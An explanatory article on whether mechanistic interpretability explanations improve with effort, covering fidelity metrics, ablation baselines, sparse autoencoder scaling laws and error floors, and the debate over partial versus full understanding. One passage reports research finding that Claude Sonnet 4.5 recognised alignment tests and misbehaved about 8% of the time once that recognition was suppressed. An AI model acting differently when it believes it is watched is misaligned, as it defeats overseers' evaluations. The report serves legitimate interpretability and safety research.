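# Do explanations of neural networks get better with more analysis effort?

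## What it means for an explanation to improve with effort

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows, so anyone who wants to know why it gives a particular answer has to work that out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for the reasons in the network's internal workings. In this field, an explanation describes how the network produces some behaviour, precisely enough to predict something measurable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard in *Evaluating Explanations*, where a valid explanation must refer to real entities inside the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that a test could refute.

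A language model reads text and predicts what comes next. Given the opening "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Suppose an analyst has a rough explanation that some component late in the network copies the name that has appeared only once. This explanation works for most sentences of this type but fails for some, and it leaves out several components that also seem to matter. If the analyst now does ten times as much work on it, how should the explanation improve?

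More analysis effort would be worthwhile if it cut an explanation's errors to a tenth, but nothing guarantees that it will. Testing whether explanations improve with effort requires a measure of effort and a measure of fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's predictions match the real network. Plotting fidelity against effort for one method on one network gives a fidelity curve. Its shape depends heavily on which measures the analyst picks.

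### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the last word can bring in information from an earlier word such as "Mary". Neurons work at one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Heads and neurons add their outputs to the vector at their position rather than overwriting it. This running total, called the residual stream, carries information from earlier layers to later ones. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on a given input.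 Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input.

The model uses the last state of the residual stream to compute a probability for every possible next token. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in real text, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero on ordinary text because it is not fully predictable.

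KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities with each other and ignores the right answer. If the model assigns probabilities p and the explanation assigns q, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two agree exactly. An explanation that makes different mistakes from the model's, equally costly on average, leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and still shows up in the KL divergence.

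Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative and checking how the output changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation uses the constant that damages the model least. Zero is the simplest choice but the hardest to defend, because there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero.

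### What the analyst can spend, and what can get better

Ten times the effort could mean ten times the computation, which costs money but takes little thought. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. This network learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which here had 16 million entries. More effort could also mean adding parts to the explanation (naming thirty attention heads instead of three, for example), writing a longer description, or spending more weeks on the problem.

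These quantities don't always change together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's size: the number of entities it posits, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Counting entities is the easiest to abuse, because a very complicated object and a very simple one each count as one. An analyst can reduce the count by twenty-nine by relabeling thirty heads as a single "name-handling module", without learning anything new. Researchers' time differs from all three measures, since a month of good work may produce a shorter explanation with the same fidelity. That progress is visible when fidelity is plotted against length, but not when it is plotted against time.

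Fidelity has at least as many meanings. One is how much of the variance of the activations an explanation reproduces. This is usually reported as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance, so a method that always guesses the average activation scores 1. Another is how much worse the model's predictions become, in cross-entropy or KL divergence, when one puts the reconstructed activations back into the running model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, scores a circuit (a subset of the network's components and connections) by the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's at the last position of the text.

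Both of these measures are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an explanation overstates the model's preference for "Mary" by two units on half the sentences and understates it by two units on the other half. Its average would match the model's exactly, even though it is wrong on every sentence. Measuring agreement on individual inputs is therefore a stricter test. A worst-case guarantee that the error never exceeds some bound on any input is stricter still, and it matters if the analyst is worried about rare behaviour.

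A method that does better on one measure does not reliably do better on another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two ways of training dictionaries on models that play board games. "Gated" dictionaries do better on the model's loss, while "*p*-annealed" dictionaries match or beat them at capturing the state of the board. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, accordingly treats good reconstruction from few active entries as necessary but not sufficient.

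An explanation can also miss the part of a network's behavior that matters. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to imitate the network. The formula accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's outputs. On the actual costs, the network accounted for 87% of the variance, an ordinary linear regression for 78%, and the imitation for only 67%. The network's advantage over linear regression lay in the 8% that the imitation missed. The network was tiny and a linear fit is not a mechanism, so these figures don't generalize to larger networks or to mechanistic explanations. But in general, a high average score limits only how much an explanation has missed, not how important the missing part is.

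### Four shapes a curve can take

The figures below are invented. They give the error of four explanations as effort rises a thousandfold.

| Shape | Effort 1 | Effort 10 | Effort 100 | Effort 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Floor at 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Little gain until nearly complete | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Rising score only: the chosen measure | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
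| Rising score only: an independent test | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Improvement is steady when every tenfold increase in effort removes the same share of the remaining error. This relation is a power law, so a plot of error against effort is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. An analyst can then decide in advance how much effort to put in for the accuracy they want.

When the error has a floor, it still falls with effort, but towards some positive number, and past a certain point more effort of the same kind barely reduces it. Gao and colleagues use the standard form for such a curve, error = αx^β + e, where x is the effort, β is negative and e is the floor. After one tenfold increase in effort, the first two rows of the table differ by only 0.05, so telling them apart requires measurements over a wide range of effort.

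A late jump in explanation quality is the discouraging case, because the analyst sees no improvement until the work is nearly done. This can happen when a behaviour depends on every component in a chain. If a circuit includes only nine of ten components and the test ablates the tenth, the circuit will reproduce none of the behaviour.

The last shape, in which the score rises but the explanation gets no better, can't be seen on the curve. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active entry, by holding an entry for every possible vector, yet it would contain no structure. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the theory group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the same problem in another setting. If an explanation is judged by whether it helps an algorithm estimate a network's average output,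 it can just state the average. ARC's remedy is to require good answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that stating one number is not enough. In practice, too, researchers can detect the problem with a second test that the method did not optimize for.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

The most common fidelity score for sparse autoencoders rescales the model's loss to a percentage:

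loss recovered = (baseline loss − explained loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The model loss is measured on the intact network. The explained loss is measured with the explanation's reconstruction in place of the real activation, and the baseline loss is measured with the activation ablated. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses zero ablation for the baseline, so an autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%.

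The share of the loss that an explanation recovers depends on the baseline. Suppose that a model has a loss of 3.0, and that the loss rises to 3.3 when an explanation replaces the output of one early layer. Setting that output to zero raises the loss to 13.0, while setting it to its average raises the loss to 4.0. Against the zero baseline, the explanation recovers (13.0 − 3.3) / (13.0 − 3.0), or 97%. Against the mean baseline, it recovers (4.0 − 3.3) / (4.0 − 3.0), or 70%. The explanation adds 0.3 to the loss in both cases, but that increase is divided by 10.0 for the zero baseline and by 1.0 for the mean baseline, so the unexplained share is 3% in the first case and 30% in the second.

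The average output is a constant, so it carries no information about the input. Used as an explanation, it would still score (13.0 − 4.0) / 10.0, or 90%, against the zero baseline.

The percentage of loss recovered can make a reconstruction seem more complete than it is. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss against a zero baseline, but GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction in place was one that a language model could reach with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the zero baseline as the main check on whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that scores from zero and mean ablation are not comparable.

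Mean ablation isn't a neutral measure either. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-scored a published circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, and the mean-ablation score rose as the researchers averaged over more sentences. One version of the circuit had a median score well over 100%, meaning that it outperformed the full model on this measure. Such percentages mean little unless researchers state what they ablated and what they replaced it with.

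### Precision has to be stated

The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob made this complaint more generally in January 2025. According to *Dmitry's Koan*, there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and a claim to have interpreted one without specifying that scale is incomplete.

Vaintrob's argument starts from two absurd extremes. The coarse extreme is a table that predicts each word from the two or three before it. Relative to an untrained network, this table reduces the loss almost as much as an 80-billion-parameter Llama model does. Yet nobody would say that the table explains Llama, and a transformer far smaller than Llama beats it. The last few per cent of the loss contain nearly everything interesting. The fine extreme is an explanation that matches the network exactly. It would have to account for noise in the training data, which examples the data happened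 to include, random choices during training, and the network's imperfect approximations of the functions it has learned.

Vaintrob also rejects the intermediate standard of asking for every mechanism that lowers the loss. Networks can use spare capacity to memorise single training examples, and each memorised example lowers the loss a little. Testing on fresh text excludes some of these memorising mechanisms but not all. A passage of obscure fan fiction that has been copied around the internet a few dozen times may appear in both the training and test data, and a mechanism that reproduces it would then count as general knowledge.

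So the analyst has to choose a level, and Vaintrob suggests defining it by comparison with other models. For example, an analyst might report that an explanation of a new model performs about as well as a model several generations older. Gao and colleagues make this kind of comparison using training compute, and their result is far more informative than the 98.2% figure.

Most interventions on a network damage it, so it can be unclear whether the researcher has isolated a real mechanism or caused odd behaviour that merely looks like one. *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, a shorter follow-up by Vaintrob, recommends repeating the intervention on versions of the network with deliberately worse performance. The preferred way to make them is to add as much noise to the weights as a chosen loss allows, in the hope that this removes memorised details but keeps generally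 useful mechanisms. If the effect persists in the degraded network and the intervention no longer does any extra harm, the mechanism is more likely to be genuine. The proposal has no results yet, and Vaintrob concedes that loss may turn out to be a poor measure of precision. The argument that some level of precision must be stated does not depend on the proposal.

### The benchmark that needs no understanding

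For one kind of question the analyst has a rival who understands nothing. Suppose the question is how often the model answers "Mary" across all sentences of the relevant type. The rival draws N sentences at random, runs the model on each and takes the average. The expected squared error of that estimate is

squared error = variance / N,

where the variance is that of the model's output across inputs. If the model answers "Mary" half the time, the variance is 0.25. A hundred sentences then give a typical error of 0.05, and a thousand give about 0.016. Ten times the effort always divides the squared error by ten, and so the typical error by a little over three. This is a fidelity curve with steady improvement and no floor, available for any network that one can run. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take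 it as the baseline that estimates computed from a network's weights have to beat.

As ARC describes it, sampling lets us infer that there is some reason for a network's average behaviour without learning what the reason is. Sampling still provides a baseline for judging explanations. An explanation whose only use is to predict average behaviour isn't worth producing if sampling predicts it more accurately with the same compute.

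Understanding a network could help most with rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take around 10^18 random runs to observe the catastrophe. An analyst who knew about the three conditions, and knew that they were independent, could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about three million runs in total. Real networks will rarely divide into independent conditions this neatly, but the example shows how a correct explanation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare risk.

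### What a partial explanation is worth

In practice, every explanation of a large model is partial, and interpretability researchers have argued openly since December 2025 about whether that matters. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are concrete problems with a measurable outcome, such as extracting a goal that other researchers hid in a model.

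Its leading example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on a set of alignment tests but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this without anything close to a full account of the model. Rob Wiblin, summarising a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, describes the hope that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help a great deal, provided that other techniques fill the gaps.

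The DeepMind team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affects performance. On this view, the early part of the curve is the valuable part. The team is accordingly sceptical of fidelity scores. It spent much of 2024 improving them for sparse autoencoders, but found that it could not say what a lower, non-zero error meant or what error would be low enough. It had also expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

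Leo Gao, the first author of the 2024 scaling paper, replied within days with a personal view, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment yields a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger reveals many false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that full understanding should carry over better to future systems, since someone who knows why a safety method works has some warning of when it will stop working. Gao grants that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the field's strongest tests, so researchers use weaker ones, and sees this as a reason to keep tightening the tests. The use of weaker tests is also a reason to be cautious about any smooth curve in the literature, since the curve may be smooth only because the test was weaker.

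Critics of the ambitious view doubt that its goal is attainable. One reply to Gao argues that answering even a single question perfectly requires the analyst to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could overturn the answer. ARC's work suggests that this is far off. *AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026 in response to the debate, presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC no longer aims for human understanding. It wants explanations that an algorithm can use, even if they are as large and unreadable as the network. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, proposes training AI assistants to predict a network's behaviour from its activations and to report their findings in a form that people can check. Its author's case rests partly on the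 expectation that explanations will improve with effort, since such assistants have an obvious way to use more compute and data.

The Sonnet case establishes that a crude explanation can be useful when separate evidence, here a change in behaviour, shows that it worked. It is weaker support for the claim that finer explanations are unnecessary. The DeepMind team notes that the direction Anthropic subtracted might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the 8% that it seemed to uncover. The team doubts this, but settling the question would require a higher-fidelity explanation of what else the direction contains.

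Both camps therefore need to know what the curves look like, and the DeepMind team has already taken a position on one of them. It observes that larger sparse autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, but that the error "shows no signs of going away".

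## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction error as the dictionary grows

The error the DeepMind team meant is the part of an activation vector that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Researchers have measured this error for dictionaries of many sizes, on several language models, and fitted curves to the results. As the dictionary grows, the fitted curves level off at a substantial error, close to a fifth of the variance for dictionaries that use around 50 active entries per token.

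### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the linear representation hypothesis, a guess about how language models store information. According to this hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of fixed directions, each standing for one concept, and only a few of the many possible directions are present at a time. If this is true, a list of the directions present and their strengths would be a readable description of the vector. An SAE is meant to learn these directions from data.

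Gao and colleagues use a version called TopK. It takes an activation vector x and subtracts a constant vector b. An encoder matrix turns the result into a list of scores, one for each entry in the dictionary (each entry is a latent). The k largest scores survive and the rest become zero. The decoder then multiplies each surviving score by that latent's direction, adds up the results, and adds b back:

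z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the matrices and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². In the small language model GPT-2, x has 768 numbers. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, the encoder computes a score for each latent and discards all but 32, so it describes x by 32 latents and their strengths.

Older SAEs have no fixed k. They set only the negative scores to zero, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the scores, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The penalty drives most scores to zero, but it also shrinks the rest below the values that would best reconstruct x. A later design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead. That number varies from token to token, so researchers report its average, written L0.

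An analyst can therefore increase either the dictionary size n or the number of active latents k. Increasing k makes every description longer and eventually makes reconstruction trivial, because 768 suitable directions can rebuild any vector of 768 numbers. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues' trends already bend at k = 512, where many latents are active on a large share of tokens. Increasing n keeps each description at k entries, but the dictionary gets longer and training takes more compute. Latents that stop activating don't count as effort. Up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' test runs stopped activating without countermeasures, though only 7% did in their largest SAE.

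### The 2024 scaling laws

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped falling, and fitted one formula to all of them:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n at all, so it is the floor. The formula is easier to read at a fixed k. With the published constants and k = 50, it becomes roughly

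L = 0.19 + 1.68 n^(−0.18)

To halve the part of the error above the floor, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.18), or about 46. The number of training tokens needed for convergence also grew, as about n^0.65, and the compute per token is roughly proportional to n. A dictionary 46 times as large would therefore need about 12 times the tokens and 550 times the compute.

A larger k allows longer descriptions and improves both the floor and the exponent. By the same formula, increasing k from 32 to 512 active latents lowers the floor from 0.20 to 0.16 and raises the exponent from 0.16 to 0.28. However, Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small k for the reason given above.

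The dictionaries behind this fit had on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The SAE with 16 million latents isn't among them, because the researchers lacked the compute to train it to convergence. They plotted a separate curve for the best error at a given training cost, where C is compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

Extrapolating this curve far beyond the data, to an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4, still leaves about 15% of the variance unexplained. Its floor is 0.09, well below the 0.16 to 0.20 from the other formula. The two series used different training rules, and Gao and colleagues consider the compute series less principled because it compares dictionaries of different sizes as if they were equally good explanations. But the gap shows that a floor is a fitted number that can change considerably with the choice of data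 and formula.

Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to have a floor, but they included a constant term for one because it substantially improved the fits. One possible reason they considered was that activations contain some unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress. They trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions and got an exponent of about 0.04, against about 0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At those rates, halving the error would take about 34 million times as many latents for the noise and 14 times as many for GPT-2. The error from a noisy component would therefore look constant over any testable range of dictionary sizes. The experiment does not show that GPT-4's activations contain such noise.

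### The curve for Gemma 2

Google DeepMind has released a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs, called Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma 2 language models. Outside researchers have used it to study the floor more closely. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took the SAEs for layer 20 of the model with nine billion parameters. They chose the one nearest to 60 active latents at each of seven dictionary sizes W, from 16 thousand to 1 million, and fitted

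FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

Halving the reconstruction error above the floor takes about nine times as many latents here, compared with 46 times as many for GPT-4. The floors at similar sparsity are almost the same, but this may well be a coincidence because the models, layers and SAE designs all differ.

The table shows the reconstruction error at five dictionary sizes. Its middle columns split this error into three parts that Engels and colleagues distinguish. All figures are percentages of the variance, calculated from the fitted curves, and the last two rows are extrapolations.

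| Latents | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| 131 thousand | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| 16 million (extrapolated) | 1.4 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.4 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 19.0 |

Within the measured range, a 64-fold increase in size removes nine points of error. If the curve continues, the next thousandfold increase removes three.

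This extrapolation depends on whether the error has a floor. A plain power law with no floor, drawn through the same two endpoints of 31.1% and 21.9%, gives an error of about 12% at a billion latents, compared with 19% for the curve with a floor. Between 16 thousand and 1 million latents, the two curves never differ by much more than one percentage point, so the choice between them depends on a slight bend in seven points. The seven SAEs also do not have exactly the same L0, which affects the error.

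Undertraining may also contribute to the bend in Gemma Scope's curve. Its training budgets did not grow in proportion to dictionary size, and *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest dictionaries are the furthest from convergence. An undertrained SAE has more reconstruction error than a fully trained one of the same size. If this mostly affects the largest dictionaries, the curve flattens early and the fitted floor is too high. The floor of 0.186 is therefore better read as a rough upper estimate than as a constant of the model. Undertraining can't explain every floor, though, because GPT-4's dictionaries were trained to convergence and their curve also bends.

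### Splitting the error

Engels and colleagues studied what the remaining error consists of. They ran Gemma on 300 passages of text and collected about 247,000 activation vectors. For each vector x, they computed the SAE's error, which is x minus its reconstruction. They then used 150,000 of the vectors to fit a linear map that predicts the error from x, and tested it on the rest. They call the part of the error that the map predicts linear error, and the part it misses nonlinear error.

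About half of the error was linearly predictable from x. The share ranged from 15% to 72% across individual SAEs and was lower for larger dictionaries. That predictability seems odd at first, because the SAE also receives x and could in principle have used whatever the linear map found.

A linear map could recover much of the SAE's error from x if much of that error consists of features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose a feature has its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and the SAE has no latent for it. The feature's whole contribution to x then ends up in the error. A linear map can recover that contribution by projecting x onto the missing direction, and it can do so for many missing features at once because nothing limits how many directions it uses. The SAE has a limited number of latents and can use only about 60 of them per token.

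At layer 20, with sparsity held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed close to 12.2% of the variance regardless of dictionary size, and only the linear error fell as the dictionary grew. Engels and colleagues infer that the falling part comes from features missing from smaller dictionaries, which larger ones gradually learn. The fitted total error levels off at 18.6% of the variance, leaving 6.4% that is linearly predictable but that no sparse dictionary seems to learn. They suggest that this remainder might be dense structure, spread over many directions at once, and propose adding a non-sparse channel to the SAE to capture it.

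Engels and colleagues propose that the nonlinear part is "introduced error". The SAE may represent a feature but get its direction or strength slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on which other latents are active. Several tests suggest that nonlinear error does differ from linear error. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each kind, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower in an automated test of how well they could be explained. A better method of choosing latents, applied to the same dictionary, cut the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder's choice of latents is not the main cause of nonlinear error.

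The linear map does more than correct a general underestimate. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if the map only stretched them, its predictions would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity is about 0.5.

The nonlinear error is, apart from its sign, the part of the SAE's output that is not a linear function of its input x. The SAE's total error is x minus the reconstruction, and a linear map can always reproduce x from x, so whatever the map fails to predict must come from the reconstruction. An SAE that always output zero would therefore have no nonlinear error, even though it would explain nothing. The 12.2% describes how this SAE behaves on these activations, not the share of Gemma's activations that has nonlinear structure.

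The split also depends on feature directions overlapping little. If they overlap heavily, a linear map cannot separate the missing features from the ones the SAE has learned, and some of the missing ones get counted as nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues saw this in a simulation, where they built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space and removed some of the directions to imitate a small dictionary. The simulation included no reconstruction mistakes, so the nonlinear error should have been zero, but it rose and then fell as they removed more directions.

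A more realistic simulation worked much better. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the artificial activations, so that they knew every feature, and added controlled amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. If overlap alone explained the nonlinear error, that error should also shrink as dictionaries learn more features, but at layer 20 it does not. Introduced error therefore plausibly explains the nonlinear error in the middle of the network. At the earlier and later layers they checked, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat with dictionary size, although there were too few SAEs there to be sure.

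### Features that absorb many latents

Language models represent some cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The account so far doesn't cover such features, because it treats a feature as a single direction that is either in the dictionary or missing. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines how these features, called feature manifolds, affect a growing dictionary.

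One model of SAE scaling treats training as the problem of allocating N latents among features, where the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). If each feature is a single direction, one latent removes nearly all of its loss and a second adds nothing, so the best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most common features. Total loss then falls as N^(−α), and a dictionary twice as large contains twice as many features.

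A circle is different because each extra latent helps a little, by letting the latents cover smaller arcs more precisely. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents. If β is larger than α, extra latents soon reduce the loss more by representing rarer features. If β is smaller, common manifolds continue to take up latents, and the number of features the SAE finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, an SAE with ten times the latents would find about five times the features.

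In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The reconstruction error was still falling, but almost all the new latents described finer and finer pieces of something already in the dictionary. (Splitting one feature into narrower ones also happens in real SAEs, and designs such as Matryoshka SAEs try to control it.)

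Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether real SAEs are in this regime, since nobody has measured α or β for a language model. Their experiments give some reason to doubt it. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their position around it, the SAEs stopped covering the manifold with extra latents and the loss levelled off early. If real features vary in strength like this, manifolds may do little harm.

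The model predicts slow improvement rather than a floor, but a slow enough power law is hard to tell from a constant. A component with the noise exponent of 0.04 would fall by only 15% over the 64-fold range of the Gemma curve.

### Curvature and dimension

Zaher and colleagues studied the floor on reconstruction error by looking at the shape of the activations. They fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and compared the curves with two main properties of each layer, intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when it is rolled up in three-dimensional space. Curvature is how quickly the activations depart from a flat surface. To estimate it, the researchers fitted one flat surface to each activation's 30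 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measured how much more variance the second surface missed.

Curvature alone was a good predictor of how much a larger dictionary helped at a given layer. In the nine-billion-parameter model, when each layer was predicted from the others, curvature explained 87% of the variation in the exponent across layers and intrinsic dimension explained 74%. Both properties change gradually with depth, so they might just have tracked a layer's position. To check this, the researchers held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers. Curvature and dimension together still explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any curve based on depth.

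These exponents are only indirect evidence about the floor, because most layers have SAEs at only two sizes. That is enough to measure a slope but not a floor, and a high floor makes the slope look shallow. Three layers in each model have SAEs at more than two sizes. In the smaller model, fits without a floor gave exponents at those layers that fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but fits with a floor gave nearly the same exponent for all three, between 0.38 and 0.40. Curvature may therefore mostly predict the height of the floor rather than the exponent.

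Six layers, three in each model, were tested with enough dictionary sizes to compare their error floors. Within each model, the floors rank in the same order as curvature and dimension. This suggests a relationship, but the orders would match by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both.

Because curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary each one independently. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total. On surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error at 4,096 latents, at 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat surfaces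 almost perfectly, as expected, since those surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs had 32 active latents to cover them.

The proposed explanation is that an SAE uses flat approximations to a curved surface, because the sums of any k directions form a flat space. The surface bends away from a flat approximation by an amount proportional to the curvature times the square of the distance from where they touch, and the SAE fails to reconstruct this difference. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that with few active latents, some of this error remains even if the dictionary is infinitely large.

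That last step fails because the dictionary's entries can lie closer together along the surface as the dictionary grows, so the distance over which the surface can bend away shrinks towards zero. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary has no error even with a single active latent, however curved the activations are. In the abstract listed by the ICML 2026 conference, *The Geometric Wall* claims that any sparse linear approximation of a curved surface must leave an irreducible residual. The experiments support the paper's more careful conclusion, which describes a residual that extra width "reduces only slowly over the widths we can train".

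### Is the floor in the network or in the method?

In principle, the floor on reconstruction error disappears if the dictionary is infinite or if k, the number of dictionary elements used to describe each vector, reaches the vector's dimension. It remains when an analyst wants a short description from a dictionary small enough to train.

The error that remains under those conditions depends on the network. With the same SAE design and training text, it varies from layer to layer, and curvature predicts a good part of the variation. Gao and colleagues also found that at a fixed k, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error and have worse scaling exponents, meaning that the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. An analyst who keeps k small as models grow should therefore expect more error at a given dictionary size.

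Much of the error floor still comes from requiring sparsity. A dense linear channel could carry the 6.4% of Gemma's variance that is linearly predictable but never picked up by the dictionary. The nonlinear 12.2% comes from the SAE's output by definition. If some features are circles or curved surfaces, a method that could use a circle as a single unit might describe them with far fewer parts. None of this guarantees that a better decomposition exists, but the measured floor is only weak evidence that nobody could explain a fifth of the variance in Gemma's activations.

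### Going back to neurons

Using a network's own neurons as the units of explanation avoids reconstruction error, since a list of every neuron's activation reproduces a layer's neurons exactly. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because the standard view was that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make such a list unreadable.

Two pieces of work challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

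If these findings hold for other models, they weaken the main reason for accepting an SAE's error. They don't yet provide a fidelity curve. A neuron with one main function may have minor ones too, and 90% of neurons need not account for 90% of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's result is also compatible with neurons representing different concepts in different texts. The list of neuron activations is exact, and error enters when someone replaces an activation with a description of the neuron's function. To measure that error, researchers would have to predict each neuron's activations from its description alone, put the predictions back into the network, and measure how much of its behaviour remains.

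## Running the model on its reconstructed activations

Reconstruction error measures the distance between a real activation vector and its reconstruction, but not whether the difference affects the rest of the network. To test that, researchers run the model up to some layer, replace its real activations x with the SAE's output x̂ at every token, and run the remaining layers as usual. They then measure the rise in cross-entropy loss, or the KL divergence between the predictions with x and the predictions with x̂.

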